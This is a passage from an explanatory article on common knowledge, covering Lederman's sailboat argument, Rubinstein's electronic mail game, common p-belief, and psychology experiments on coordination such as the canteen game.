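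The same reasoning applies to other facts. If we vary width, curvature and colour as well as height, then for all the contestants commonly know, the boat is a piece of canvas on a pole. Applied to small differences in how loud or high a voice sounds, the argument implies that nobody has common knowledge that a speaker uttered words rather than animal noises. If we continue in this way, then for all the contestants commonly know, Roman is a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the contestants have no common knowledge at all.

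In ordinary life people combine sight with hearing, memory and what others tell them, which may make the original premises false. Lederman replies that these sources combined still leave some small inexactness. But the argument doesn't prove that people never have common knowledge, because it requires the lesson about eyesight to be public, and public lessons of this kind are rare.

### Replies to the argument

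Critics have challenged the third premise, which requires that Roman be unable to rule out a case in which he misjudges the mast and Columba doesn't. A defender of common knowledge could say that when the mast does look the same to both, Roman can know that it does, so the path has no first step. But it is hard to explain how he could know this, given how often two people's impressions differ slightly.

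Bozdag and Roy offer another reply, which replaces knowledge with Lewis's reasons to believe. Lederman thinks that the premises are at least as plausible when "justifiedly believes" replaces "knows". They therefore disagree about whether a person can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out that it is false. In everyday cases this seems possible. A passenger has good reason to believe that the nine o'clock bus will come, though she can't rule out a breakdown. If Roman's reason is like hers, he also has reason to believe that the mast does not look 291 cm tall to Columba, and the argument fails at that step. However, on this reply something can be common knowledge in Lewis's sense and still be false.

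Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, defines common knowledge by how people's minds are connected instead of by a list of levels. On this account, a group has common knowledge of a fact when its members are united in a state of mind whose contents must be true, and symmetrical signals such as eye contact help to unite them. The truth principle therefore still holds, and a failure at the 38th level need not count against the account. But the account then describes something other than C_G.

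### Acting without common knowledge

The contestants can have reason to press their buttons even if they lack common knowledge. Roman can see that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so he wins $1,000 by pressing if Columba presses too, and loses $100 if she doesn't. Pressing is therefore worth it if he thinks the chance that she will press is better than one in eleven.

According to Lederman, Roman is confident because he has seen how people behave. When a pattern of actions is obviously best for everybody, people usually do their part, which is why strangers seldom collide on the pavement. Roman only has to notice that Columba is looking at the boat too, without working out what she knows about what he knows. Lederman reads Lewis as holding a similar view, that we can explain what people do without appealing to their expectations about one another's expectations.

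This is compatible with Halpern and Moses's proof that the two generals need common knowledge to attack. Their generals accept no risk of attacking alone, whereas Roman will accept a small risk for a large prize. Gonczarowski and Moses make a similar distinction. In their games about attacks, common knowledge (in their event-based sense) determines when an attack is possible if the loss from a failed attempt is infinite. If the loss is finite, a probabilistic version of common knowledge determines this instead.

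### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes a game in which many levels of knowledge are not nearly as good as common knowledge, even for people who accept some risk. Lederman's survey article *Common Knowledge* (2017) gives a version with simple payoffs.

Alma and Bob each choose an action, A or B. Playing A always pays 0. A fair coin determines what B pays:

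- On heads, B pays 1 if the other player also plays B, and −2 if not.
- On tails, B pays −2 whatever the other player does.

Only Alma sees the coin. If it lands heads, her computer emails Bob's. The computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, until one gets lost. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. At the end, each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

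| What happened | Alma's count | Bob's count | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tails, no messages | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heads, first message lost | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Heads, second message lost | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Heads, third message lost | 2 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| Heads, fourth message lost | 2 | 2 | 0.03645 |

The table continues without end, but we can work out what the players do row by row:

- If Alma's count is 0, she knows that the coin landed tails, so she plays A.
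- If Bob's count is 0, the chance of tails is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Even if Alma always played B on heads, B would pay him −1.73 on average, so he plays A.
- If Alma's count is 1, either her message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The chance that her message got lost is 0.05/0.095, or about 53%, and in that case Bob's count is 0 and he plays A. B therefore pays her at most −0.58 on average, so she plays A.
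- If Bob's count is 1, there is again a 53% chance that his own last message got lost. In that case Alma's count is 1 and she plays A, so he plays A too.

The same reasoning applies to every higher count. A player whose computer is waiting for a confirmation always thinks it more likely that the last message got lost than that the reply did, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. With a loss rate of ε, the chance that the message got lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is more than a half. B is worth playing only if the chance that the other player plays it is more than two thirds.

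Even if only one message in a thousand gets lost, so that the computers send a thousand messages on average when the coin lands heads, the players still choose A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with payoffs of 2, 0 and −4 and reaches the same result.

If Alma and Bob had common knowledge of heads, they could both play B, and neither would gain by switching. With any finite number of confirmations, A is the only choice consistent with both players being rational and commonly certain that they are. So in this game, even many levels of knowing what the other knows don't have nearly the same effect as common knowledge.

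The result depends on the endless confirmations, though. Suppose Bob's computer cannot reply. When the coin lands heads, Alma's only message reaches him with 90% probability. If he plays B whenever he receives it, Alma's expected payoff from B is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and Bob's payoff is 1 when the message arrives. They can therefore both play B, although Alma doesn't know that Bob knows about the coin. Rubinstein noted that any fixed limit on the number of messages makes coordination on B possible. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate without deeper levels of knowledge as long as messages seldom get lost.

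Many people find it hard to believe that two players who have exchanged a hundred confirmations would refuse to play B. Lederman suggests that we might then attribute this false prediction to the assumption that the players are commonly certain of each other's rationality. On that reading, the game is evidence against using common certainty to explain how people behave.

### Common p-belief

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different way to measure how close a group is to common knowledge. A person p-believes a statement if she gives it a probability of at least p. A group has common p-belief in φ if there is some true statement ψ such that, whenever ψ is true, every member p-believes both φ and ψ. This definition replaces knowledge with p-belief in the induction rule for common knowledge. When p is less than 1, common p-belief can differ from the endless list "everyone p-believes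 φ", "everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes φ", and so on.

This notion accounts for both versions of the email game. In the version with one message, let ψ be the statement that Bob has received it. Whenever ψ is true, Bob is certain of both ψ and heads, while Alma is certain of heads and gives ψ a probability of 0.9. They therefore have common 0.9-belief that the coin landed heads, and 0.9 is more than the two thirds that playing B requires.

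In the version with endless confirmations, any suitable ψ must exclude tails, so there is an earliest row of the table where ψ is true. One of the players cannot tell that row from the one before it, which is more likely and where ψ is false. That player gives ψ a probability of at most 0.045/0.095, or about 47%. This holds for every suitable ψ, so the players never reach two thirds, however many messages they exchange.

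*Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, summarises the general result that common p-belief with p close to 1 supports approximately the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge. For example, if a general sends twenty messengers, each with an even chance of getting through, and at least one arrives, the generals have common p-belief in the plan for a p above 0.999999.

Lederman doubts that common p-belief explains what real people do. The theorems about it usually assume that the players are commonly certain of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, but the sailboat argument suggests that people are rarely commonly certain of anything. Under comparable assumptions, Roman and Columba lack even common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Even if the theorems' assumptions are false, players who simply take the rules of a game for granted may still behave as the calculations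 predict.

### Messengers and loudspeakers

Psychologists have tested whether people treat levels of knowledge differently from a public announcement. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. The four experiments included 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

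In one version the participant is a baker, who can make hot dog buns if the butcher makes hot dogs. Whether this pays depends on the day's price. One group learned the price from a messenger and heard nothing about the butcher. A second group also learned that the butcher knew the price. A third learned all this and also that the butcher knew that they knew it. A fourth group learned that a loudspeaker had announced the price to everybody.

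The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that only about 10% of the first group tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of the second and third groups. Knowing that the partner knew therefore made a large difference, but one more level of knowledge made little. More people tried after the loudspeaker announcement than in any other condition.

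The loudspeaker may have worked because a broadcast is easier to understand than a nested message, rather than because it supplied infinitely many levels. Lederman's survey article cites experiments in which people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. A baker who hears about what the butcher knows that she knows may doubt that he followed his half of the story. So someone who thinks that four levels are enough for coordination could still explain the preference for the loudspeaker.

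### The canteen game

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, avoid nested messages by letting arrival times determine the levels of shared knowledge. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. They would like to have coffee together, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Players start with a bonus of $10 and lose up to $9.21 of it in a round where they choose different places.

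The two players never have common knowledge that both have arrived before 9:00. If one arrives at 8:10 and the other at 8:20, the second can't rule out that the first arrived at 8:30. In that case the first couldn't rule out that the second arrived at 8:40, and so on. After four steps the possible arrival time is 9:00, so three levels of "everyone knows" are true and the fourth is false. Only a pair who always go to the office can be sure never to choose different places. If they are always fully confident in their choice, they keep $9.80 over ten rounds.

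The 802 participants, 680 of them online and 122 in university classes, played differently. They chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50. When at least one player in a pair arrived at 8:50, the two went to different places almost half the time. The online players ended with $2.36 on average, and only 14% of the online pairs finished all ten rounds with any money left. Players changed their choices little after a costly mistake.

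Going to the canteen at 8:30 was a reasonable choice, however. A colleague who arrives at 8:20 or 8:40 will very probably go there too, and a player who insisted on the office would lose money against such players. The players' mistake was in their beliefs about the game. When asked what arrival time would be safe if they could agree on one beforehand, fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is none. 89% said that on arriving at 8:10 they had common knowledge that both were in time, although some of them may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

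The players distinguished between knowing that both were in time and not knowing it, which is why their choices changed between arrival times of 8:40 and 8:50. They barely distinguished among the deeper levels of knowledge, except that their stated confidence fell slowly as the arrival time approached 9:00.

### Eighteen levels

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked what people think others are entitled to believe. In their first study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one version, the two see a car crash together. In another, Sally hears from her roommate that Edward saw a crash, but Edward doesn't know that she has heard. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward was having thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six layers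 of knowing.

When Edward and Sally had seen the event together, average certainty was 88% for the event itself and between 72% and 76% for two, four and six layers. Nobody can follow a sentence with eighteen layers, so for that depth participants chose among three commentators: one who thought that the characters' knowledge continued however many layers were added, one who thought that it did not, and one who had no idea. After the shared event, 63% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23% when only Sally knew that the other knew.

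The second study replaced the stories with cartoons, in which two security guards see someone spill coffee in a library. Of the 57 participants, 89.5% sided with the first commentator when the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, but only 17.5% did so when neither guard could see the other. Even in the second case, participants gave the guards' nested thoughts a certainty of 30% to 36%, though none was justified. Two of the three researchers made the same kind of mistake when they designed the study, crediting a character with a level of knowledge that the cartoon did not support, until the third noticed.

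These results fit Lewis's account better than the account in terms of knowledge, because participants judged that people who share an event have reason to believe the statement at any level, not that anyone actually believes the one at the eighteenth level. The studies also asked only for judgements about fictional characters, who had nothing to coordinate.

Such a question also can't show that people grasp infinite depth. People will side with the first commentator if they see that every level follows from a shared event, but also if they lose track after three levels and assume that the rest hold. The canteen players suggest that the second kind of reasoning is common, since most of them claimed common knowledge at 8:10, when the fourth level could already be false.
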